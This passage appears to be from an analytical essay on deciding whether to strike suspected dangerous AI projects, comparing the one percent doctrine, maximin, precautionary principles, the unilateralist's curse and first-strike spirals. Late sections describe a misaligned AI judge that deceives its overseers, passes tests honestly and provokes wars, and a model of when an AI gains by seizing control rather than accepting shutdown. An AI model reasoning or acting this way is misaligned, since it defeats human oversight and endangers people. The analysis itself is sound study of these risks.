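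At a 1% suspicion, acting against an AI project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point. If acting also has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, it adds four times as much risk as it removes.

Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction could in principle have justified the invasion, if officials had good grounds to expect low costs and few new risks. They doubt that anyone made that calculation carefully, and they want a government office to review proposals for preventive war.

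### When rivals reason the same way

When one government adopts a rule, others can adopt it too. In 2004 a United Nations panel on security threats rejected preventive war by single states on these grounds, writing that "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Stern and Wiener add that a country such as North Korea might then strike first, without expecting to win, in the hope of destroying the American leadership.

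Paulos imagines a young man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger, thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the stranger will shoot him, and shoots first. By the same rule, the stranger has a stronger case for shooting first if he knows that the young man follows the doctrine, because the chance that the young man will shoot is then far above 1%. The doctrine can therefore lead to a shooting even if neither man wants a fight.

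Two states could reach this position over data centres. If one announces that it will treat a 1% chance that an AI project is dangerous as a certainty, its rivals must consider an attack from it more likely, even if all their projects are harmless.

### The best case for the doctrine

Stern and Wiener report that people tend to neglect rare disasters they have never experienced, and exaggerate them after one has happened. A defender of the doctrine could argue that officials who hear "1%" may forget the report, and that telling them to respond as if the danger were certain might at least make them respond. Anonymous Liberal, a critic of Bush's policies, does not think it is crazy to take a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion in an American city very seriously, and objects mainly to how arbitrarily the administration applied the rule. Paulos also grants that a chance below 1% can justify acting,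 as when people take vaccines against diseases they are unlikely to catch.

The 2001 case gives this defence some support, because an agency that had dropped the matter as improbable would have learned less. Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb* reports Tenet's complaint, in his memoirs, that Pakistani interrogators first treated the scientists too deferentially to learn much. The case progressed after a Western intelligence service told the CIA that the two men had discussed with al-Qaeda how to build a nuclear device. In The Christian Science Monitor's *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, describes learning of that conversation as "the galvanizing moment".

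Harmouch (2026) goes further, arguing that al-Qaeda might have acquired or built a workable nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed its base in Afghanistan and won Pakistan's help. Even if that is right, the invasion did not depend on treating a 1% chance as a certainty. American forces entered Afghanistan in October 2001, before Cheney's remark, because of attacks that had already killed almost 3,000 people.

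The doctrine is easier to defend if "response" means investigation. Suppose the government faces the same hundred 1% suspicions and each inspection costs 1 unit. It inspects every project, sends a second, independent team to those the first team flags, and acts only if both teams flag a project. It spends about 111 units on inspections and 90 on acting, and saves an expected 405, so it comes out about 204 units ahead instead of 4,500 behind. Investigating every suspicion is worthwhile here because inspections cost little, and officials still rely on evidence before they use force.

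Supporters of preventive war don't need the doctrine either. John Yoo, a lawyer in Bush's Justice Department, proposed judging such a war by the probability and size of the attack it would prevent, how well it would work and what it would cost. Those are the quantities in the break-even formula. A government using his test would have to estimate them, though it could still go to war on poor estimates.

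### Small probabilities in arguments about AI

It is hard to find a prominent writer on AI who argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies a missile strike. Those who stress small probabilities usually ask for milder measures. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Wall Street Journal* that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it was unacceptable. He wanted independent experts to check AI companies' safety methods. In the example, a measure that costs 1 unit and prevents the catastrophe one time in ten is worthwhile at a probability of 1%, so his argument can justify inspections without justifying force.

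The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that lowering the risk of extinction by a tiny fraction of one percentage point could be worth more than a billion lives, because the future could contain so many people. He was arguing about humanity's priorities and did not propose attacking anyone. If someone did use his figures to justify a strike that carried a 2% risk of an equally bad war, the threshold for striking would still be 4% or above, so a 1% suspicion would not be enough.

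Officials could also adopt the doctrine by accident. When they rehearse the kind of crisis that CNAS wants them to simulate, they will plan a response to a danger they assume is real. If an actual but doubtful report arrives years later, their plan will contain a response designed for a confirmed danger, unless they also wrote down how much evidence that response requires.

### Yudkowsky and MIRI on enforcing a halt

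Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, does call for force. In his March 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he urged governments to agree on a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth, and he explicitly denied that he meant a remote chance. His position therefore differs from the one percent doctrine, though critics could confuse the two because both pair an unproven danger with a drastic response.

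He and Soares repeat the claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, with a forbidden data centre destroyed only if diplomacy and warnings fail. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that members comply.

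If Yudkowsky is right that a particular project is 90% likely to end in catastrophe, and the risk of war is 2%, the expected loss in the example is 900 units from waiting and 520 from acting, so acting is clearly better. He also has a consistent reason to accept the risk of war, since he expects a nuclear war to leave survivors and a superintelligence to leave none. His conclusion doesn't come from inflating a small number, so a critic would do better to dispute his 90% or his belief that strikes would work.

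But the 90% applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, and a suspicious site may never produce one. If a site has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance that it leads to catastrophe is 4.5%, even on Yudkowsky's view. That is below the 14% threshold, so the government should wait.

A treaty would change this. If nearly every country had agreed to monitoring, the owner of a harmless data centre would have little reason to refuse it, so a large hidden site would be much stronger evidence of a forbidden project. If that evidence put the chance of a forbidden project at 60%, the probability of catastrophe would be 54%. Destroying the site would also be more likely to prevent the catastrophe, since the treaty would already have stopped other projects that might have replaced it. The case for airstrikes is much weaker without the treaty, so a government can't use the argument for enforcing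 one to justify bombing a rival on its own.

An advocate who can't persuade an official that the chance of extinction is 90% may argue instead that even a 1% chance is reason enough to act. That may well justify chip tracking, which costs little and makes a later halt easier to enforce. But a worldwide halt would also delay whatever medicines and growth safe AI would have brought, so an official who believes the chance is 1% can consistently support tracking and oppose a halt.

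## Rules that look only at the worst case

Some officials will refuse to estimate how likely the danger is. Economists call their situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that people can't measure some chances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term for cases where people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

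Sunstein considers the objection that every decision implies some probability anyway. He answers that anyone could also work out probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but the dogs might still have no idea of the odds. He admits that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range.

One way to fill the gap is to treat every possibility as equally likely. If officials list only two possibilities for the suspicious building, dangerous and harmless, the probability of danger is 50%, and the government in the illustrative example should strike. If they instead list one dangerous use and a dozen harmless ones, such as cloud services, weather forecasting and film animation, the probability falls to 1 in 13, or about 8%. The government should then wait, although nobody has learned anything new about the building. Sunstein calls this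 method essentially arbitrary.

Other rules do without probabilities altogether. Cheney's rule inflates a small probability, while these rules never ask for one.

### Maximin

Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, if a strike on a dangerous project counts at its average loss, the worst outcome of striking is a loss of 550 and the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 1,000, so under maximin the government should strike.

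The 550 is an average, though. A government would lose either 50, if the strike works, or 1,050, if it fails. The next table lists the two outcomes separately.

| | Dangerous, and a strike would work | Dangerous, but a strike would fail | Harmless | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 50 | 1,050 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Now the worst outcome of waiting is slightly better than the worst outcome of striking, so the government should wait. The project and the missiles are the same as before, but the recommendation changed because the average of 550 relies on a probability, the 50% chance that a strike succeeds. An official who trusts that figure but has no idea how dangerous the project is can reasonably use the average. An official who can't estimate either the danger or the chance of success has to list the failed strike as a separate outcome.

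Once the table has a column for failures, maximin rules out every protective measure that adds any loss and might not work. Under maximin, the government should wait even if the project is certainly dangerous and a strike would succeed 999 times in 1,000. It should also refuse an inspection that adds 1 unit of loss, because the inspectors might miss the danger. A homeowner who reasoned this way wouldn't buy a fire extinguisher, because the house might burn down anyway and he would also have lost the price of the extinguisher.

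### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances.

In the example, the largest regret from striking is 50, the net cost of a false alarm, and the largest regret from waiting is 450, the net cost of a missed threat, so under this rule the government should strike. Listing the failed strike separately raises the largest regret from waiting to 950 and leaves the largest regret from striking at 50, so this time the recommendation does not change.

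The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar case that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published in 1997. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do no good. The chemical harms animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, while the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. Under maximin the managers should do nothing, because the worst outcome of treatment is a loss of 17, compared with 12 if they do nothing. Under minimax regret they should treat the lake, because their largest regret would be 5, compared with 7 if they do nothing. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, since he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

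Minimax regret ignores how likely the danger is, so the regrets of 50 and 450 stay the same whether the probability is 90% or one in a million. With only two options and two possible states of the world, the rule always leads to the same choice as treating both states as equally likely, which brings back the arbitrary 50%.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose officials consider a secret operation that would stop, without any loss, exactly those dangerous projects that a strike can't stop, but would cause a loss of 1,200 if used against any other project. The largest regret is then 1,200 for the operation, 1,050 for striking and 1,000 for waiting. The government rejects the operation, but because it was added to the options, the government now prefers waiting to striking.

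The possibility of war also changes which choice is recommended. If a strike on a harmless project starts a war as bad as the feared catastrophe, the government loses 1,050 when it could have lost nothing. That regret is greater than the 950 from waiting, so the government should wait. If the war would do less than 900 units of harm, it should strike. Under either rule, a 2% chance of war counts the same as a one-in-ten-million chance, as long as officials list war as a possible outcome.

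### Using a range of probabilities

An official who can't give a single figure for the danger may be confident that it lies between 1% and 30%. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for such cases, under which people judge each option by its highest expected loss in the range. At a danger of 30%, the expected loss is 200 from striking and 300 from waiting, so the government should strike. If the range stopped at 5%, it should wait.

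The official should be equally pessimistic about the strike. If its chance of success could be as low as 10% and its chance of starting a war as high as 5%, the highest expected loss from striking is 370, and the government should wait even if the danger could be 30%. An official who assumes the worst only about the project will therefore be biased towards striking.

A more moderate approach gives the worst outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of this approach based on a wish to avoid risk instead of a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose the government counts catastrophes at double their size. The break-even probability falls from 10% to 5%, or from 14% to 9% if there is a 2% risk of an equally bad war. Because the war gets the same extra weight, the threshold in that case can't fall below 4%,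 however much weight the government gives to catastrophes.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, which the Bush administration's case for preventive war resembled, has many versions. Under a weak one, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The break-even formula already meets this requirement, because a government with a 10% threshold acts long before it has proof.

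A strong version of the precautionary principle came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the damage would not be serious or irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under a strong principle, the company in the opening example would have to stop building until it showed that its data centre was safe.

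Stern and Wiener measure how precautionary a policy is by how early and how strict it is. By both measures, bombing a half-built data centre is about as precautionary as a policy can be.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but objects to the strong version, which demands strict controls whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive. He argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but deprive others of good ones. The cost of a regulation can itself lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to die younger. By one disputed estimate, a rule that costs $200 million could lead to as many as 30 deaths.

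Under a strong precautionary principle, a government could not strike an AI project, because the strike might start a nuclear war, and it could not wait, because the project might end in catastrophe. It also could not send spies, because that might provoke a confrontation, or ask the owner to stop, because that might give the owner time to finish.

In practice, people escape the paralysis by applying the principle to one danger and ignoring the rest. The political scientist Benjamin Friedman found this habit throughout American defence policy. For example, Congress required customs agents to search every cargo container for weapons, which would slow deliveries and raise shipping costs. He thinks hawks and doves differ in which risks they fear most, not in how cautious they are overall.

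Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, made a similar argument in March 2004 when he defended the invasion of Iraq as a precaution against terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction. Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, points out that Blair told his audience it was "not a time to err on the side of caution" while asking them to take precautions against disaster. Runciman concludes that this kind of argument can justify anything.

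Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall finds two unstated assumptions in the objection: that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions require a severe danger, and in many historical cases the two risks were far from equal. For instance, governments ignored early warnings about asbestos, and the resulting lung disease did far more harm than early controls would have done.

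This reply works well for asbestos but less well for an attack on a nuclear power, because nuclear war is also a severe danger. The philosopher Daniel Steel covers both cases by requiring that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. If evidence of a given quality is enough to justify a strike, then evidence of the same quality that the strike could cause a war is enough to forbid it. Steel's test removes the paralysis, since the government can still choose measures that carry no comparable danger, such as inspections or chip tracking. Anyone who accepts the test therefore can't use the precautionary principle to defend a strike without showing that a catastrophic war is much less plausible than the AI catastrophe.

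### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophic event. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

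The first two reasons correct for known mistakes, so they apply even when officials have good estimates. They support acting at the break-even probability instead of waiting for a higher one, but give no reason to act below it. The third reason brings back maximin. Sunstein (2024) thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't lead to very large losses. He warns that removing the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he accepts strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of the measures turn out to be unnecessary.

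### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out in 2006 when maximin is a reasonable form of precaution, building on conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. Suppose you must choose between an option that will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and one that will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is plainly sensible. Gardiner would use maximin only when four conditions hold:

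- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes on the list are realistic threats.

Sunstein notes that the condition about gains can make the rule trivial. If people can avoid a catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they don't need a principle to justify doing so, but in most real disputes the precaution requires giving up a lot. He also points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is judging its probability.

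*There is no core to precaution (2009)* argues that Gardiner's rule doesn't capture people's intuitions about precaution, and that several different practices from navigation together capture them better.

Even on Gardiner's terms, the case for a strike fails if the strike could start a war. Maximin is attractive because it guarantees a tolerable minimum, but a strike can't guarantee one, since it might fail or cause a disaster of its own. Both striking and waiting could have unacceptable outcomes, so Gardiner's condition about such outcomes doesn't favor either option. Most people would also care about the cures and economic growth that a harmless project might have produced.

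Climate policy fits the conditions for such a rule better than attacks on AI projects do. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon defends strong measures against climate catastrophe by comparing two worst cases. In one, people have wasted money on needless precautions. In the other, survival on Earth has become very difficult. A government that bombs an AI project in a nuclear-armed country can lose far more than money, even if the project was never a threat.

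A developer deciding whether to start its own training run comes closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions. If the run might end in catastrophe and nobody else could attempt it, the developer can guarantee a tolerable outcome by not starting, though it would lose some sales. Its owners might care a great deal about those sales, but the public might reasonably care less. If a rival could do the same run, the developer can no longer guarantee a tolerable outcome by holding back.

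Runciman allows one possible exception to his criticism. It might make sense to treat a danger to all human life, such as a ten-mile-wide asteroid heading for Earth, differently from other risks, even if it were fairly unlikely. He didn't think terrorism was such a danger. People who fear extinction from misaligned AI think they face one, but the exception is harder to apply to the fear of domination by a rival.

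Runciman thinks there was a better argument for invading Iraq than the precautionary one. Even when nobody can measure a threat, a government can compare the dangers of acting in different places and at different times, and attacking Iraq was much less risky than attacking North Korea or Pakistan. Blair reportedly used to explain the choice of Iraq in private by saying "Because we can." This comparison accounts for the dangers of acting, but a government that relied on it alone would choose targets for their weakness. It might bomb an AI project in a small country while leaving a more dangerous one in a nuclear state untouched.

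### Pascal's mugging

Expected-loss reasoning can also go wrong in the opposite way, by letting an enormous loss outweigh a tiny probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth betting that God exists. In a version Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him using magical powers. Pascal thinks there is about a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. The mugger then offers him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

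Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to say where. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that, for any certain loss, however large, some tiny chance of a big enough loss is worse. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in the 2022 article *In Defense of Fanaticism*.

The main argument for treating a tiny chance of an enormous loss as worse than a certain smaller loss proceeds in small steps. It begins with a certain loss of 1,000 units. A 99% chance of losing a thousand times as much seems worse. Multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the loss by 1,000 again seems worse still. After 2,000 such steps, the chance is about one in 500 million and the loss is too large to imagine. If each step makes things worse, the last gamble must be worse than the certain loss. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that at some step a slightly smaller chance matters more than any increase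 in the loss, or that a series of changes for the worse can end in something no worse than the starting point.

The main argument against fanaticism is that it lets the least believable claims control decisions. If a mugger promises a vast reward for your wallet and you doubt him, he can promise a bigger one. A second mugger can promise an equally vast reward for keeping the wallet. The choice then depends on which absurd story is slightly more probable, and nobody can judge that.

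Opponents have proposed ways to stop this. Some cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Others ignore probabilities below a cut-off, but the result then depends on how people divide up the danger. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over 1,000 sites. Each site has a one in 10 million chance, so a government that applies the cut-off to each site separately ignores the whole danger.

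The dispute affects a decision about an AI project only if the estimated probability of catastrophe is tiny. Suppose officials put it at one in a billion. With no risk of war, the illustrative strike would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe caused a loss of more than 100 billion units, which is 100 million times the loss in the example. With a 2% risk of war, the war would also have to be less than one forty-millionth as bad as the catastrophe. Only someone fanatical about tiny probabilities would strike on such grounds, and they would also have to consider the tiny chance that the project would save humanity from some other disaster.

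Serious estimates of the danger from suspicious projects are far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Under the assumption used earlier, even a large data centre picked at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of hosting a dangerous project, and many homeowners insure against fires that are no more likely in a given year. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a 5% danger as Pascal's mugging. The comparison is fair when an advocate responds to each lower estimate of the probability by describing a larger catastrophe.

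## What happens when several actors apply the same rule

The rules so far assume that one government decides alone. In practice, several governments may watch the same project while its owner watches them. If they all apply a rule that works well for one careful government, it can produce many more false alarms than any of them intended.

### Five states and one project

Suppose five states each send their own inspectors to a harmless project, and each team has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging it, whatever the other teams find. The chance that all five clear it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each state may act alone and attacks when its own team flags the project, the chance of an attack is 41%, compared with 10% for a single state with an equally accurate team.

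Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, all the actors want what is best for everyone and differ only in their random errors of judgement. If any of them can go ahead alone, the one who most overrates the action decides for the group. When an action's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of four actors does so about half the time.

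One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have released them, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also makes dangerous projects more likely. If five developers could each release the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that somebody releases it is again 41%.

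Requiring several states to agree changes the rates of both false alarms and missed threats. The table applies four rules to 1,000 projects, of which 50 are dangerous, and assumes that each team flags 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones.

| Who must raise the alarm before anyone acts | Harmless projects attacked, out of 950 | Dangerous projects left alone, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
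| One state, as the only judge | 95 | 5 |
| Any one of five states | 389 | Almost none |
| At least three of five states | 8 | Fewer than 1 |
| All five states | Almost none | 20 |

Under the last rule, each state has a veto, and a single mistaken "safe" verdict protects a dangerous project. Bostrom and his co-authors regard this as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. A majority vote produces far fewer false alarms and missed threats than a single judge, provided the teams err independently.

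### Remedies for the curse

The simplest remedy is for the states to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Intelligence agencies may refuse because sharing would expose their sources. Even when the evidence is shared, people often still disagree about it.

A state that can't consult the others can still correct its judgement. Its decision to act matters only if nobody else would have acted, so it should ask how likely the danger is if its alarm is the only one. In the example, one alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and each of the four clean reports divides them by 9. From a base rate of 5%, the probability falls to less than 1 in 10,000. But the other states' silence is evidence only if they have examined the project. If they have never heard of it, the probability after the lone alarm is 32%.

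Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each actor should be in a simple case where actions are as likely to be good as bad and everyone follows the same policy. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the action looks better than neutral by about half the standard deviation of the actor's errors in estimating its value. With four, the margin should be a full standard deviation.

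Actors can also agree to defer to the group when they act, even if they privately disagree. They might follow existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different sources. They resumed after agreeing on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

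The model assumes that everybody has the same aims, but rival states do not. Suppose all five agree that a project is 6% likely to be dangerous, but their thresholds for acting are 5%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The state with the 5% threshold will attack, although nobody has misjudged the evidence. Sharing more evidence wouldn't stop it, and it has little reason to accept a vote it expects to lose. A vote among states able to strike would also exclude the countries that would suffer from the war but could not start it.

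Another objection is that lone actors have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites the original paper's admission that history may not favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons. Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor, after the United States declined to attack, is a rare case in which a lone attacker looks right in hindsight. But bombing a nuclear power could do so much more harm than leaking documents that Ellsberg's example is weak support for it.

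### When the judges are AI systems

Governments may use AI systems to judge other people's projects. Systems trained on similar data, or copied from one model, will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five states used identical copies, the copies would agree about every project, and a vote would be no better than one judge. It would wrongly condemn 10% of harmless projects, compared with 0.9% if the judges erred independently.

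If the five states all made the same errors, the unilateralist's curse would be weaker, because the chance that at least one of them attacks a harmless project would fall from 41% to 10%. But they would also all miss the same 10% of dangerous projects.

Even when the systems share only some of their errors, a majority vote loses most of its advantage. Suppose a common flaw makes all five systems flag the same 8% of harmless projects, while separate errors bring each system's total to 10%. A majority then wrongly flags about 8%. When all five raise the alarm, the odds of danger rise by a factor of at most about 11, because the common flaw alone makes all five flag 8% of harmless projects. Officials who treat the alarms as independent might instead calculate a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. Governments can estimate the overlap by testing all the systems on past cases whose answers are known.

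The problem is worse if a misaligned system supplies the evidence, because its errors may serve its own goals. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that their system would call every project dangerous. At a base rate of 5%, its alarm should raise the probability of danger to 20% instead of 32%. If they put the chance of such deception at 40%, the alarm should raise the probability to just under 10%, which is below the threshold in the example.

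A more careful deceptive system might clear projects that suited it and flag a laboratory that was developing better ways to detect misaligned AI. Its measured false-alarm rate would then be useless, because it could behave honestly during tests. Officials would need evidence the system could not have altered, such as findings from inspectors who visit the project and choose what to examine.

### The spiral of first strikes

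Two states can also fight when neither wants to. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) shows how this can happen, using a model in which two leaders simultaneously decide whether to strike or hold back. A leader who strikes incurs a penalty whose size only that leader knows. Striking while the other side holds back also brings a gain, and holding back while the other side strikes brings a loss larger than that gain.

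Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 5, the loss is 100, and each leader's cost of striking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90.

1. Leaders with a cost below 5 strike whatever they expect, because the gain alone is worth it. They are 5.6% of all leaders.
2. A leader with a cost of 8 would prefer peace. Holding back carries a 5.6% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 5.6. Striking costs 8 but probably brings the gain of 5, for an expected loss of about 3.3, so this leader strikes too.
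3. The same holds for every leader with a cost below about 10, so now 11% of leaders will strike.
4. The higher risk frightens leaders with costs up to about 16, and so on. After twelve rounds, every leader strikes, including those who would have borne a cost of 90.

The spiral can stop only if some leaders would hold back even when certain of an attack. In the next table, the gain and the loss stay the same while the highest possible cost of striking varies.

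| Highest possible cost of striking | Leaders who strike whatever they expect | Leaders who never strike | Leaders who strike in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5.6% | None | 100% |
| 110 | 4.5% | 9% | 33% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 50% | 5% |

A few leaders who would never strike make a large difference, because they give everyone else less reason to fear an attack. Making an attack less damaging also helps. In the first row, halving the loss to 50 cuts the share of leaders who strike from 100% to 11%. Similarly, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This conflicts with MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so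 that the threat of sabotage works.

Talks might break the spiral, but every leader, even an aggressive one, wants the other side to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two states that almost certainly both prefer not to arm, but would each arm if they expected the other to. Their later paper explains how talks can work. The most peaceful and the most aggressive leaders both send a conciliatory message, while leaders in between prefer to send a tough one because it removes their doubt about what the other side will do. Two tough messages lead to peace, since neither sender is the kind who strikes regardless. One tough and one conciliatory message lead to war. After two conciliatory messages, the peaceful leaders take the risk of holding back. If the gain from striking is small enough, the probability of peace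 is close to one. Real governments may not interpret a rival's threats this precisely.

A third party can make the spiral worse. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon, whose visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 helped spark a Palestinian uprising. A misaligned AI that wanted two states to fight could likewise provoke them by making each expect an attack from the other.

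In this model, a leader who strikes avoids the loss of 100 even if the other side strikes too. That assumption fits the summer of 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia could mobilise. It fits a raid on data centres less well, because the victim would still have its missiles. With AI, the pressure to move early might instead come from the technology. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block any attack. If leaders believe this, each has a deadline for attacking, and neither can be sure when the other's falls.

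People and an AI system could face a similar standoff. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that gains 1 unit in each period it runs, values each later period at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance per period that its overseers will shut it down. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the system and seizing control about 99, minus whatever it loses in the attempt, so it will seize control if it would lose less than 49. If the system loses nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable peace exists, because its overseers have reason to shut it down first.

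By the same formula, if the chance of shutdown were only 0.1% per period, seizing control would be worth only 8 units more than cooperating. Overseers who often shut systems down on false alarms could therefore give a misaligned system more reason to resist. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the system in the 1% case would need more than a 51% chance of success before trying, even if the attempt involved no other losses.

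### When harmless projects hide

Owners also respond to a government's threshold. Suppose a strike would cost the owner of a harmless data centre 100 units, and hiding the site would cost 4 and halve the chance of a strike. If an open site has a 2% chance of attack, the owner expects to lose 2 units by staying open and 5 by hiding, so the site stays open. If a lower threshold raises that chance to 10%, the owner expects to lose 10 units by staying open and 9 by hiding, so the owner hides the site.

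Secrecy then becomes weaker evidence of danger. If 80% of dangerous projects hide and 20% of harmless ones do, finding that a project is hidden multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 4. At a base rate of 5%, that raises the probability to 17%, which is enough to justify acting in the example. If fear of attack raises the share of harmless projects that hide to 60%, the multiplier falls to 1.3 and the probability rises to only 6.6%.

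A government that still treated secrecy as it had before would make many more mistakes. Among 1,000 projects, 570 harmless ones would be hidden instead of 190, while the number of hidden dangerous ones would stay at 40. Openness would also be less reassuring, since an open project would have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.3%.

### Spying, bluffing and preventive war

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses game theory to model a country that wants a bomb and an enemy that may attack it, each anticipating the other's choice. The country secretly decides whether to build the bomb. If it doesn't, it can open its facilities to prove this, but some regimes would rather be attacked than lose face by doing so. The enemy relies on spies who are right with a known probability, and it would rather attack by mistake than leave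 a real bomb alone.

The main result is that worse intelligence about a country's weapons program can make its enemy more aggressive. A country that badly wants the bomb is more likely to build it if it thinks the enemy's spies may miss it. The enemy knows this, so it distrusts even a reassuring report.

In the paper's worked example, the enemy's spies are right 80% of the time, and 90% of regimes are the kind that never open their facilities. Such a regime builds a bomb 82% of the time. When it doesn't build one and the spies correctly report this, the enemy still puts the chance of a bomb at about 53%, and attacks in 37.5% of such cases. If the spies were right more than about 86% of the time and preferences stayed the same, the enemy would never attack after a report of no bomb, and would sometimes hold back even after a report of one.

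The suspect also gains from this restraint, so it might benefit from leaking accurate information to the spies watching it. These results assume that an attack always destroys the bomb and that the victim can't hit back. Neither assumption holds for an attack on the United States or China.

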